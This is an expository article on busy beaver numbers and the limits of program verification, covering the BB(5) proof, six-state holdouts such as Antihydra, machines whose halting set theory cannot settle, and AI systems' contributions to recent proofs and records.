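The value for 41 bits is far smaller than the one for 40 because the terms must have exactly the stated length. The shortest way to pad a term is to wrap it in a function that ignores its argument, which adds two bits, so a 40-bit term that produces a large value can be padded to 42 bits but not to 41. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly news page, dates the proof of the 41-bit value to 7 August 2026, after contributors had resolved 237 doubtful terms.

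A 49-bit term found by Gustavo Melo produces a result larger than *Graham's number*, as Tromp proves. To get Graham's number, one starts with n = 4 and replaces n by 3↑…↑3 with n arrows, 64 times in all. The first replacement gives 3↑↑↑↑3, and the final result is far larger than the known bound for BB(6). The smallest Turing machine known to run for more steps than Graham's number has 14 states, or 168 bits in Tromp's encoding. Some researchers believe that seven states are enough. Tromp has bet Ligocki $1,000 that nobody will prove this within ten years.

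### What depends on the programming language

The length at which programs become unmanageable depends on the language. Tromp notes that one could cheat by designing a language in which the one-bit program 0 outputs any chosen number. The value of a busy beaver function at a fixed length therefore applies only to the language for which it is defined.

Ord defines a version of the busy beaver function for Python, where n is the length of the program in characters, and the same can be done for any language that can express every computation. In each of these languages, the function still eventually exceeds every computable function f. The same proof works because it needs only a fixed program for f plus the digits of n.

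One language can also lag only so far behind another. Suppose language A lets a program carry raw data, and an interpreter for language B written in A takes c bits. Every self-delimiting n-bit program in B then becomes a program of n + c bits in A with the same output. The largest output in A at n + c bits is thus at least the largest output in B at n bits, where c depends on the two languages but not on n. Tromp describes a variant of the lambda calculus with raw data for which this bound holds against every other language.

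### Machines that nobody would write

Busy beaver machines do not resemble ordinary code. The search for them selects only for long runs, which no normal programmer aims for. Aaronson remarks that human programmers explore only tiny corners of the space of possible programs, and that good programming practice often makes those corners even smaller.

BB(n) is a worst case, and a single machine can set it. It doesn't measure how long a typical program runs, whether written by a person or drawn at random. Most two-state machines that halt do so within two steps. The log cleaner might well finish in a second, and a simple proof might show that it always does.

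A decider must be right even about programs that run for exceptionally long, whereas a partial decider can leave them undecided and still be useful on ordinary code.

Someone could also write such a program on purpose. Suppose a version of the log cleaner first simulates the current six-state champion and, when the simulation halts, deletes a file outside the log folder. The champion does halt, so on an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory the program violates its safety specification, and a sound verifier must not certify it. Yet no test could reveal the violation, because no real computer would get as far as deleting the file. The server's owner would notice only that the old logs were still there. If the specification included a deadline, such as one hour, the program would visibly violate it on the first night.

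## Settling every small machine: five states done, six states open

In 2024, the bbchallenge collaboration finished determining whether each two-symbol Turing machine with five states halts. No one has done this for any larger number of states. The work took two years and involved hundreds of people, most of them without an academic post. The result, BB(5) = 47,176,870, is the fullest verification so far of a whole class of programs, since a computer has checked the verdict on every machine in the class. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Tristan Stérin, who founded bbchallenge in 2022, presented the paper on the proof in June 2026 at STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference.

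### From 17 trillion machines to 181 million

Many of the 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, five-state machines differ only in entries that the machine never uses, or in the names of their states. Blanchard and colleagues avoid these duplicates by filling in each table only as the run requires:

1. Start with an empty table and run the machine from a blank tape.
2. When the run reaches an empty entry, count the machine as halting there. Then make one copy of the machine for each way of filling that entry, and run the copies.
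3. When a proof shows that a run will never reach another empty entry, stop. The remaining entries make no difference.

The first entry needed is for state A reading 0. Mirror-image machines behave alike, so only moves to the right need checking, and any new state can be called B. This leaves four copies. In two of them, the machine stays in state A and runs to the right forever, so each covers all 21^9 (about 794 billion) ways of filling the other nine entries. The other two next need the entry for state B reading 0. Each has 12 ways to fill it, using two symbols, two directions and the states A, B or C. D and E are left out because either would only be C under another name.

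The procedure leaves 181,385,789 machines with five states, compared with 858,909 for four states and 61 for two. Nobody could have known the five-state figure in advance, because step 3 requires a proof that the machine never halts.

### How the partial deciders work

The proof passes each machine through a series of partial deciders (bbchallenge calls them simply "deciders") until one of them gives an answer.

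| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Local patterns | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata | 23 | 0 |
| Finite automata with weights | 17 | 0 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

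The halting machines were easy to settle because all but 183 of them stop within 4,100 steps, and even the champion is quick to simulate. Almost all the work went into proving that the non-halting machines run forever.

**Loop detection.** The altered two-state machine whose block of 1s grows by one every five steps is a typical loop. Writing down only the state and the symbol read at each step gives B0 A1 B1 B1 B1, then the same five pairs again. The loop detector looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row like this, and then compares the head's positions at the start of each round. There are two cases in which it can conclude that the machine never halts:

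- The head is in the same place both times. The machine then repeats the same moves on the same cells.
- The head is at the same end of the visited tape both times, as in the example, where it stands on a new blank cell to the right of the block. Each cell that the machine reads in the next round is then either blank or was left by the previous round exactly as that round found the corresponding cell. The next round must therefore go the same way.

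About 86% of the loops that this method found are of the second kind.

**Local patterns.** Many machines never repeat themselves exactly. A proof that such a machine runs forever can use an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. If no halting configuration meets the condition, the machine never halts. The invariant may also hold for configurations that the machine never reaches, which makes it easier to find.

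The second method builds an invariant out of short stretches of tape. It records only the state, the symbol under the head and the nearest n cells on each side. Blanchard and colleagues give an example with n = 3, in which the machine is in state B reading 0, with 011 on its left and 100 on its right. Suppose the table entry is "write 1, move right, go to C". The method then does the following:

1. It moves the window one cell to the right. The left side becomes 111, the head reads 1, and the right side becomes 00 followed by an unknown symbol.
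2. It looks up which three-cell patterns beginning with 00 it has already recorded on the right. If these are 000 and 001, it adds one new local pattern for each.
3. It treats every new pattern in the same way, and goes back to old ones whenever a new stretch of tape might fit them.

If the method reaches a halting entry, it returns "don't know", because the pattern that led there may never occur in the real run. If instead no new patterns appear, the collection is complete and the machine never halts. The procedure always ends because only finitely many patterns of a given width exist.

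This simple version settled about 5.1 million machines. The method settled about 887,000 more when each cell also carried a short record of the states in which the head had visited it.

The repeated-blocks method uses a different simplification. Once a block such as 01 occurs, say, three times in a row, the method treats the number of repeats as "three or more" and follows every case this allows.

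**Finite automata.** A *finite automaton* is a program with a fixed amount of memory that reads a string once, symbol by symbol, and then accepts or rejects it. To use one here, we write a configuration as a string, with the state's letter just before the cell under the head, for example 00A0011. Extra blank cells at either end must make no difference to the automaton's answer. It proves that a machine never halts if it meets three conditions:

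- It accepts every configuration in which the machine is about to halt.
- Whenever it accepts the configuration after a step, it also accepts the one before.
- It rejects the blank tape in state A.

The first two conditions imply that the automaton accepts every configuration that leads to a halt, as can be shown by working backwards from the halting configurations. The third condition implies that the starting configuration does not lead to a halt.

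Finding a suitable automaton can take weeks of brute-force search, but checking the conditions is quick. The automaton is therefore a *certificate*, meaning evidence that a simple program can check to confirm a verdict. The proof contains 23 such certificates, found in advance. An automaton with a fixed amount of memory cannot make some comparisons, such as testing whether a tape of any length has equally many 0s and 1s. The certificates for 17 further machines use automata that also add up a weight as they read, which makes such comparisons possible.

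### The last thirteen machines

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, not counting those that reduce to others. Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian programmer known online as Skelet, had already identified all thirteen in 2003. Ten belong to two families of similar machines, and the other three are Skelet #1, #10 and #17.

Skelet #1 enters a loop of the kind that the first method detects, but only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps. Each repetition then takes 8,468,569,863 steps. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the loop with a simulator that skips over many steps at a time.

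Skelet #10 keeps two counters, one at each end of the tape, and would halt if they ever got out of step. Both write numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the two before it), so 17 is written as 13 + 3 + 1.

The last machine to be settled was Skelet #17, which keeps a list of whole numbers on its tape. It halts only if the first two numbers are both zero and all the others are even. Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that this never happens, and mxdys found a different proof that a computer could check. That proof takes up nearly 7,000 of the about 38,000 lines for all the machines together.

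### What the Rocq check adds

Earlier work on small machines required a lot of trust from readers. Allen Brady's 1983 proof that BB(4) = 107 ended with a set of machines whose printed histories he had examined "to the author's satisfaction". Georgiev's 2003 program left only 43 five-state machines open, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code.

The BB(5) proof is written in Rocq (formerly Coq), a *proof assistant* whose core is a checker, a small trusted program that tests whether a proof is valid. The proof first establishes that the enumeration misses no relevant machine and that each partial decider is right whenever it gives an answer. Rocq then runs these algorithms on all 181,385,789 machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

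A sceptic therefore has to trust Rocq and read one file of 121 lines, which defines Turing machines and states the theorem. The only extra axiom is that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. Rocq experts reviewed the proof to make sure it did not exploit a bug in the checker. The same code also confirmed Brady's value for four states.

According to BusyBeaverWiki, Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, another proof assistant. By 14 July the translation lacked only the proofs for Skelet #17, which followed on 16 July, and Skelet #1, which followed on 25 July. Lean has its own checker, so a bug in Rocq's would be unlikely to affect both versions. A translation gives less protection against a mistake in the definitions, because it can copy the mistake.

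The verdicts form a halting table of the kind described earlier, with a proof for every entry, but they apply only to runs from a blank tape. Blanchard and colleagues list as an open question whether some five-state machine is universal. If one is, no algorithm could decide, for every input, whether it halts.

### Six states: 608 holdouts

With six states, the same enumeration produces about 33 billion machines. Partial deciders and some 2,000 individual proofs have settled whether almost all of them halt. The machines not yet settled are called *holdouts*. BusyBeaverWiki's page on BB(6) gives 608 holdouts as of 30 October 2026, counting machines with equivalent behaviour as one. Counted separately, there are 1,303, or about one in 25 million of the machines enumerated.

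The list had 1,326 entries at the end of 2025 (BusyBeaverWiki, *File:BB6 holdouts 1326.txt*, 2025). More than half of the decrease since then came in September and October.

| Date | Six-state holdouts, up to equivalence |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2025 | 1,326 |
| Start of July 2026 | 1,094 |
| 28 July 2026 | 1,064 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

Progress often comes in batches, because one idea can settle a whole family of machines. The list of 24 September, for example, left out 31 counting machines with similar behaviour that mxdys had just settled. Every method so far has failed on the remaining holdouts, so the trend in the table is not a good reason to expect an empty list by the spring.

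In August, contributors used accelerated simulators to run several holdouts until they halted. Simulating the whole list for 10^13 steps had not found every machine that halts.

### What AI systems have contributed

AI played almost no part in the original BB(5) proof. Blanchard and colleagues report that nobody used AI code completion to write the Rocq version. They also cite a 2024 test in which AI systems proved 58 of the first 100 lemmas (intermediate results) in the four-state proof. Two years later, Claude helped translate the whole five-state proof.

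AI has also produced new results, the most complete of which is the value of BBB(4), the *beeping busy beaver* for four states. In this variant, a machine beeps whenever it enters one chosen state, and its score is the number of steps until the last beep. The machine must eventually stop beeping, but it need not halt. Deciding whether machines in general stop beeping is strictly harder than deciding whether they halt, as is Turing's question about endless printing.

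A contributor called carrino used Claude to settle the 290 four-state machines that were still open in a Rocq proof, and finished on 2 August 2026. BusyBeaverWiki gives the result as BBB(4) = 32,779,478, compared with BB(4) = 107. Nick Drozd found the winning machine in 2021. It moves in one direction forever after its last beep.

In August, mxdys reported that a language model had written Rocq proofs for 20 six-state holdouts, along with 32 other Rocq proofs. The model had also helped find settings that let existing partial deciders settle ten more holdouts. Two of the 20 proofs had been reviewed when mxdys announced them. Sixteen of the other 18 concerned one family of counters, which mxdys had fully settled by 4 September. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's rise in solved machines to AI solvers.

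Busy beaver problems suit language models because Rocq rejects an invalid proof, whoever wrote it. A model can fail many times and waste only computing time, and nobody has to trust its reasoning. A person still has to check that the theorem being proved is the intended one.

Work on Fractran, a programming language whose programs are lists of fractions, suggests where this approach stalls. In August a contributor used Claude Opus 4.8 to write two partial deciders for Fractran programs of size 23. Within days, these deciders and further proofs reduced the number of undecided programs from 21,233 to 13. Twelve of those 13 behave much like Antihydra, a six-state machine that nobody has been able to settle.

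### Antihydra

Contributors picked Antihydra out of the six-state holdouts in June 2024. This is the whole program:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move right, go to A |
| B | write 0, move left, go to C | write 1, move left, go to E |
| C | write 1, move left, go to D | write 1, move left, go to C |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 0, move left, go to B |
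| E | write 1, move left, go to F | write 1, move right, go to E |
| F | halt | write 0, move right, go to A |

Antihydra's behaviour depends on a sequence that starts at 8, in which each term is 3/2 times the previous one, rounded down. The machine halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

The machine keeps track of this with a block of 1s that serves as a counter. The counter starts at 0, goes up by two for every even number and down by one for every odd number. If an odd number comes up when the counter is already at 0, the machine halts. The first twelve numbers give:

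| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 | 454 | 681 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |

Odd and even numbers seem to come up about equally often, in no obvious order. If they behaved like tosses of a fair coin, the counter would gain half a point per number on average.

We can also work out the chance that it ever falls below 0. Let p be the chance that the counter ever drops to one less than its present value. With probability 1/2 the next number is odd and this happens at once. Otherwise the counter goes up by two and has to come down three levels, which has probability p³. So

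p = 1/2 + p³/2.

The equation has two positive solutions, p = 1 and p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Because the counter drifts upwards, p must be less than 1, so it is about 0.618. From a counter value of a, the machine halts only if the counter drops a + 1 levels, which has probability p^(a+1). After the twelve numbers above, this probability is 0.618^13, or about 1 in 520.

Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of halting at 0.618^1,073,720,885, or less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. The exponent corresponds to a counter that has already passed one billion. Busy beaver researchers call such a machine "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously".

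### Why the probability is not a proof

Each number in the sequence starting from 8 determines the next, so whether Antihydra halts does not depend on chance. The calculation shows only what would happen if the sequence behaved like coin tosses.

The comparison with coin tosses is exact for a starting number chosen at random. Among the starting numbers from 0 to 2^k − 1, every pattern of k odd and even numbers occurs exactly once. With k = 2, for example, 0 gives even-even, 1 gives odd-odd, 2 gives even-odd and 3 gives odd-even. This is a good reason to expect most starting numbers to produce patterns typical of coin tosses, but it does not prove that 8 does.

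Some starting numbers give long runs of odd numbers. From 1, the rule gives 1 again, so every number in the sequence is odd. From 1,025, which is 2^10 + 1, the first ten numbers are all odd, ending with 39,367. Any number that is one more than a multiple of 2^k begins a run of at least k odd numbers. If the sequence from 8 ever reached such a number with k larger than the counter, Antihydra would halt. A proof that it never halts has to rule out this and every other pattern that would make it halt, at every later point in the sequence.

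Nobody knows how to do that. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeating a similar rule (halve an even number; triple an odd one and add 1) always leads to 1. Probability can also mislead. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine that provably never halts, although a poor probabilistic model predicted that it certainly would. Another six-state machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting, which is little evidence either way.

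Researchers call a small machine a *cryptid* if deciding whether it halts amounts to solving a hard open problem in mathematics. They have found about a dozen six-state cryptids besides Antihydra. The label is an unproven judgement about difficulty, so there may be a proof settling whether Antihydra halts that nobody has thought of yet. In August 2026 contributors could not agree on which machines qualify, and Ligocki suggested treating the label as a matter of degree.

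### Difficulty does not rise smoothly with size

Loop detection and local patterns settle all but two of the 858,909 four-state machines. They leave 6,837 of the 181 million five-state machines unsettled, and choosing the right settings for another general method settled most of these. The six-state machines include Antihydra, a cryptid. Blanchard and colleagues call it surprising, and lucky, that no cryptid has five states.

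The hardest machine of a given size can't get easier as the size grows, because anyone can add an unused state to a smaller machine. Most machines of each size have still been easy, though, and a few have taken a large share of the effort. A program's length is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Antihydra's table fits in seven bytes. The log cleaner takes up 1,000 bytes, but if its only loop goes once through a fixed list of files, a few lines are enough to prove that it stops.

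In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5). Blanchard and colleagues quote him and make the same prediction about BB(6), "perpetuating a long standing tradition". To refute it, someone would have to prove whether Antihydra halts.

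## Short programs whose halting the usual axioms cannot settle

Somebody may yet use ordinary mathematics to settle whether Antihydra halts. But if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, certain larger machines run forever and the axioms cannot prove that they do. The smallest known machine of this kind has 215 states and fits in about half a kilobyte.

### A machine that looks for a contradiction

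Mathematicians call the standard axioms of set theory ZF, after Ernst Zermelo and Abraham Fraenkel, or ZFC if the list includes the axiom of choice. In principle, nearly all published mathematics follows from ZFC. A proof in ZF is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. We can therefore write a program Z that does the following:

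1. It goes through all finite texts, from the shortest upwards.
2. It checks whether each text is a valid proof in ZF.
3. It halts if it finds a valid proof of 0 = 1.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 1, so Z halts if ZF is inconsistent and otherwise runs forever.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. ZF meets both conditions. ZF can also prove the statement "the program Z runs forever if and only if ZF is consistent". A ZF proof that Z runs forever would therefore yield a ZF proof of ZF's consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZF is consistent. So if ZF is consistent, Z runs forever and ZF cannot prove it.

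### Why consistency is only half of what independence needs

A statement is *independent* of a theory if the theory can neither prove nor refute it. The argument so far shows only that ZF cannot prove that Z runs forever. ZF might still prove, wrongly, that Z halts.

If a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves that a machine never halts, then the machine never halts. If it did halt, say after 1,000 steps, those steps would give a proof in the theory that it halts, and the theory would be inconsistent. However, a consistent theory can prove that a machine halts when it actually runs forever. For example, if ZF is consistent, then so is ZF with the extra axiom "Z halts", although this axiom is false.

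Assuming that ZF is *ω-consistent* is enough to exclude such errors. This means that ZF never proves that some whole number has a property while also proving that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) places this assumption strictly between consistency and soundness.

If a verifier's axioms are merely consistent, its users can rely on a proof that a program never deletes a forbidden file, but not on a proof that the program finishes.

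### From which size ZF can prove no busy beaver value

Suppose ZF could prove the value of BB(n) for some n at least as large as the number of states in Z. We could then simulate Z for BB(n) steps and see that it was still running. ZF can prove the result of any finite calculation, so it could prove this too, and hence prove that Z never halts. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(n) or any explicit upper bound on it. It can still prove lower bounds, since every machine that halts provides one.

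For a theory T, let N be the smallest size from which T can prove no value of BB. Below N it can prove them all, because anyone who knows BB(n) can find the smaller values by running the smaller machines for BB(n) steps. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the range for ZF as

6 ≤ N ≤ 215.

The lower bound comes from the proof of BB(5). Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki, everything this proof uses can be formalised in ZF. The range for ZFC is the same, since the axiom of choice does not change what can be proved about Turing machines.

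### From 7,910 states to 215

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit bound.

| States | Date | Found by | Formalised in Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | |
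| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Ketchersid, with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | with Claude |

Yedidia and Aaronson wrote their program in a language they designed and compiled it into a Turing machine. Aaronson recalls that the first version had roughly 400,000 states. They eliminated most of these by having the machine write a compact program on its tape and then interpret it. An entry in the machine's transition table can point to any of thousands of next states, so it can store far more information than the single symbol it writes.

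Another way to save states is to search a simpler theory for contradictions. The machines by O'Rear, Riebel and Wade leave out the axiom of regularity, which forbids, among other things, sets that contain themselves. In published correspondence about these records, Ligocki and House explain why any contradiction in ZF would still appear without this axiom. If ZF contains a contradiction, every line of its proof can be rewritten to refer only to sets built up in stages from the empty set. For these sets, the remaining axioms are enough to prove regularity and all the other axioms of ZF, so the rewritten proof reaches a contradiction without using regularity as an axiom. The theory behind the 230-state machine seems to have just one axiom schema, a template that generates infinitely many axioms, according to a post by the mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026).

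The record took nine years to fall from 748 states to 432, then halved in a month, mostly with the help of AI. Before the 254-state machine, Mira had used GPT-6 Astra in September to find machines with 387, 314 and 256 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki.

Formal checks matter more here than for most software because testing cannot confirm that a machine is correct. A correct machine should run forever, but one with a bug might too. Ligocki wrote that all the records down to 432 states could contain small errors, since nobody seemed to have tried to verify them formally. The 7,910-state machine also depends on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The last three machines in the table come with Rocq proofs.

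BusyBeaverWiki lists no smaller machine for ZF after 21 October. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that a contributor used GPT-6 Astra on 16 November to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent, and therefore that this machine runs forever, so the bound for ZF is still 215 states.

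By the earlier formula, the table of a 215-state machine takes

430 × log₂(861) ≈ 4,193 bits,

or 524 bytes. About a third of this merely records which name each state has, so 355 bytes would be enough to single out the machine. The log cleaner, at 1,000 bytes, is longer.

### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Chaitin proved the same kind of limit using program length. By his incompleteness theorem, every consistent theory of the kind Gödel considered has a number L such that the theory cannot prove of any particular string that printing it requires a program longer than L bits. All but finitely many strings do require a longer program, because there are only finitely many programs of up to L bits.

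To prove the theorem, write a program that lists the theory's proofs until one of them shows, for some string s, that no program of at most L bits prints s. The program then prints s. Its length is

t + 2 log₂ L + c bits,

where t bits are enough to list the theory's proofs, about 2 log₂ L bits store L, and c bits hold the other instructions. If L is larger than this total, the program itself has fewer than L bits and prints s. The theory could confirm this by following the run, so it would contradict itself.

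Suppose ZF could prove, for every program of at most n bits that runs forever, that it never halts. We could then decide whether any program of at most n bits halts by running it while listing ZF's proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof appeared that it never would. Any procedure that decides this for all such programs must be at least about n bits long, but this one is only slightly longer than the shortest program that lists ZF's proofs. There is therefore a program, not much longer than that shortest one, whose halting ZF cannot settle.

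ZF cannot prove whether some programs longer than its axioms halt, but it can still prove things about others. For example, code without loops or calls is easy to certify at any length.

In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin asked for someone to program ZF so that the theorem would include a specific number of bits. Yedidia and Aaronson offered their 157,819-bit machine as an answer. The 215-state machine is smaller, at about 4,200 bits.

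### Is the true threshold below 20?

Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20), and that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove BB(10). One reason was that a handful of people had taken only a few years to reduce the number of states known to suffice for unprovability in ZF from more than a million to fewer than a thousand, which was probably still far more than necessary. The other was that machines with five or six states already lead to problems like the Collatz conjecture. After the six-state record of June 2025, Aaronson wondered whether the threshold for ZF might be 7, 8 or 9. When a reader asked what large numbers had to do with the threshold, he answered "Truthfully I have no idea", but still thought he should lower his estimate.

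The records since then fit the conjecture but come nowhere near proving it. A 20-state table holds about 254 bits, or 32 bytes. All the known machines test set theory for contradictions, either directly or through a statement such as Friedman's. To reach 20 states, someone would have to fit that test into 32 bytes or find a much simpler problem that ZF cannot settle. Nobody knows of a problem for ZF as simple as the well-known examples for Peano arithmetic, such as Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers grow enormously but always reach zero eventually.

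A long run is weak evidence that ZF cannot settle whether a program halts, since ZF can prove that the six-state champion halts. A resemblance to the Collatz conjecture is also weak evidence, because Conway's proof that a generalised Collatz problem is undecidable concerns a whole family of problems. Aaronson notes that, for results of this kind, the particular case that ZF cannot settle will usually have to encode something like a search through ZF's theorems, which makes it long.

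Refuting the conjecture would be even harder, since the obvious way is to prove the value of BB(20). Aaronson expects that to be astronomically harder than settling P versus NP, the central open problem of complexity theory.

### No computable limit on the length of a proof

Even when ZF can prove that a program never halts, the proof may be too long to find. Only finitely many machines have n states, so for each n, some proof length is enough for every n-state machine that ZF can prove never halts. But no computable function of n gives such a length.

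To see this, first suppose that a procedure R could always determine whether ZF proves that a given program never halts. Write a program Q that does the following:

1. It reconstructs its own text, which any general-purpose programming language allows.
2. It runs R on that text.
3. If R returns "provable", it halts. If R returns "not provable", it enters an obvious endless loop.

If R returns "provable", Q halts. ZF can prove this by following the run. It also proves that Q never halts, so ZF is inconsistent. If R returns "not provable", Q enters the loop. ZF can prove this too, by following the run up to that point, so Q's non-halting is provable and R is wrong. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, R cannot exist.

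Suppose that a computable function f(n) limited the length of the shortest proof for every n-state machine that ZF can prove never halts. We could then check every text of up to f(n) symbols for such a proof. That would be a procedure like R, which is impossible.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, shows how far program length and proof length can differ. BusyBeaverWiki records that in September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. By the formula above, its table takes 267 bytes. Claude's proof of the hypothesis in November has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Six checkers accepted it. A much shorter proof may exist, but its length cannot be estimated from the machine's size.

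Stronger axioms can greatly shorten proofs. For example, a program could go through all texts of up to 10↑↑10 symbols, loop forever if one of them proves a contradiction in ZF, and otherwise halt. Anyone who assumes that ZF is consistent can prove in a few lines that this program halts. ZF can also prove it, because the run is finite, but any such proof is too long to write down.

### What stronger axioms can settle

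People who rely on proofs in ZF already assume that ZF is consistent, so they have as much reason to believe that Z runs forever as to believe those proofs. If they add "ZF is consistent" as an axiom, they can prove in one step that Z runs forever.

Programmers can already use today's proof checkers to prove some statements that the usual axioms cannot settle. According to *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026), Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals* is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that the sets below any one of them satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proved the consistency of ZF from a small part of Lean's logic and formalised the proof.

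Each stronger theory also leaves unsettled whether some machine halts. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that searches for contradictions in ZFC plus an axiom that much larger infinite sizes, called subtle cardinals, exist. If Lean's logic is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever, because the machine tests a theory stronger than Lean's. For every n there may be some further axiom that settles BB(n), but Aaronson points out that nobody could have a systematic way of finding these axioms, because that would make BB computable.

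### What this means for verifying useful code

The usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether some half-kilobyte programs halt, but this does not make verification hopeless. The theorems show only that such programs exist, and people had to work hard to fit set theory into the known examples. A log cleaner does not need to contain any set theory. Its programmer has a reason to expect that the loop through the files ends, and turning that reason into a proof takes a tiny part of ZF.

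No theorem guarantees that every useful program has a reason of this kind. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has a clear purpose, and Aaronson reports that it fits in 27 states, but nobody knows whether it halts. A system that generates code by trial and error and keeps whatever passes its tests may also produce a program that works for no reason anyone has identified. Busy beaver hunters find their machines in much the same way.

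The malicious log cleaner described earlier could run Z instead of the six-state champion, and delete a forbidden file if Z ever halts. If ZF is consistent, this version is safe, but a sound verifier that uses only ZF cannot certify it. The server's owner can refuse to install it and ask for a version that does not run Z. The owner loses nothing useful, because deleting old logs does not require running Z.

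Refusing programs that cannot be verified is a greater drawback when the program's job involves proofs. An AI system that replaces its own code whenever it can prove the new version safe has to rely on the axioms behind those proofs. Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, limits how far the system can justify that reliance using the same axioms.

Proofs have no length limit, and this affects even ordinary code. If a verifier has searched for a week without finding a proof, the program may be faulty, its correctness may be independent of the axioms, or the proof may take another day to find. No formula based on the program's size can determine when the owner should stop waiting.

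## Easier questions: halting within a limit and halting for most programs

The log cleaner's owner may only need to know whether the program stops within an hour, because a longer run is useless even if it eventually stops. The owner might also accept a tool that can tell whether most programs stop and returns "don't know" for the rest.

### Programs with a fixed amount of memory

A real computer has finite memory, unlike a Turing machine, which has an endless tape. Suppose a program has m bits of memory, counting everything that can change during a run, including its variables, its position in the code and any files it writes. This memory has at most 2^m configurations. Suppose also that the program is deterministic, so its current configuration determines its next step, and that it receives no input during the run. If it is still running after 2^m steps, it has been in some configuration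 twice and will repeat the same loop forever.

A verifier can detect the repetition without storing all these configurations by running two copies of the program, one at double speed. If the program halts, the faster copy halts first. If it loops, both copies are eventually in the same configuration at the same time. This takes little more than 2m bits of memory.

The wait is impractically long even for a program with 50 bytes of memory. Those 400 bits allow about 2.6 × 10^120 configurations, more than Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the universe has performed. A program that counts through every value of those 50 bytes before stopping would take that long to run, although a one-line proof shows that it stops. The log cleaner can change the server's disk, so its m is in the trillions.

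If input can arrive during the run, a repeated configuration no longer proves that the program loops, because different input may follow the second time. The verifier then has to consider every possible input at every configuration, which is still a finite search.

### Halting within t steps

The *bounded halting problem* is to decide whether a program p halts on an input x within t steps. We can always decide this by running p for t steps. The problem's difficulty depends on how we write t. In binary, one million takes only 20 digits, and each further digit doubles the largest possible t, so the simulation can take exponentially long compared with the combined length of p, x and t.

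The problem is *EXPTIME-complete*. EXPTIME contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in at most 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c, where n is the length of the input. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to this class and that every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. For a problem that a machine M solves within 2^(n^c) steps, the reduction changes M so that it loops forever instead of answering "no". The answer for an input x is then "yes" exactly when the changed machine halts on x within 2^(n^c) steps (plus a few for the change). This limit takes only about n^c binary digits to write down, so the reduction runs in polynomial time.

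Limiting memory instead of time gives a different result. Suppose we ask whether p halts on x using at most s cells of tape, and write s as a row of s ones, so that the question is at least as long as the memory it allows. This problem is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and all of its problems are in EXPTIME. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so a fast general method for programs with little memory remains possible, although few researchers expect one. Bounded halting with t in binary, by contrast, provably has no polynomial-time method.

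### Why no general method beats simulation by much

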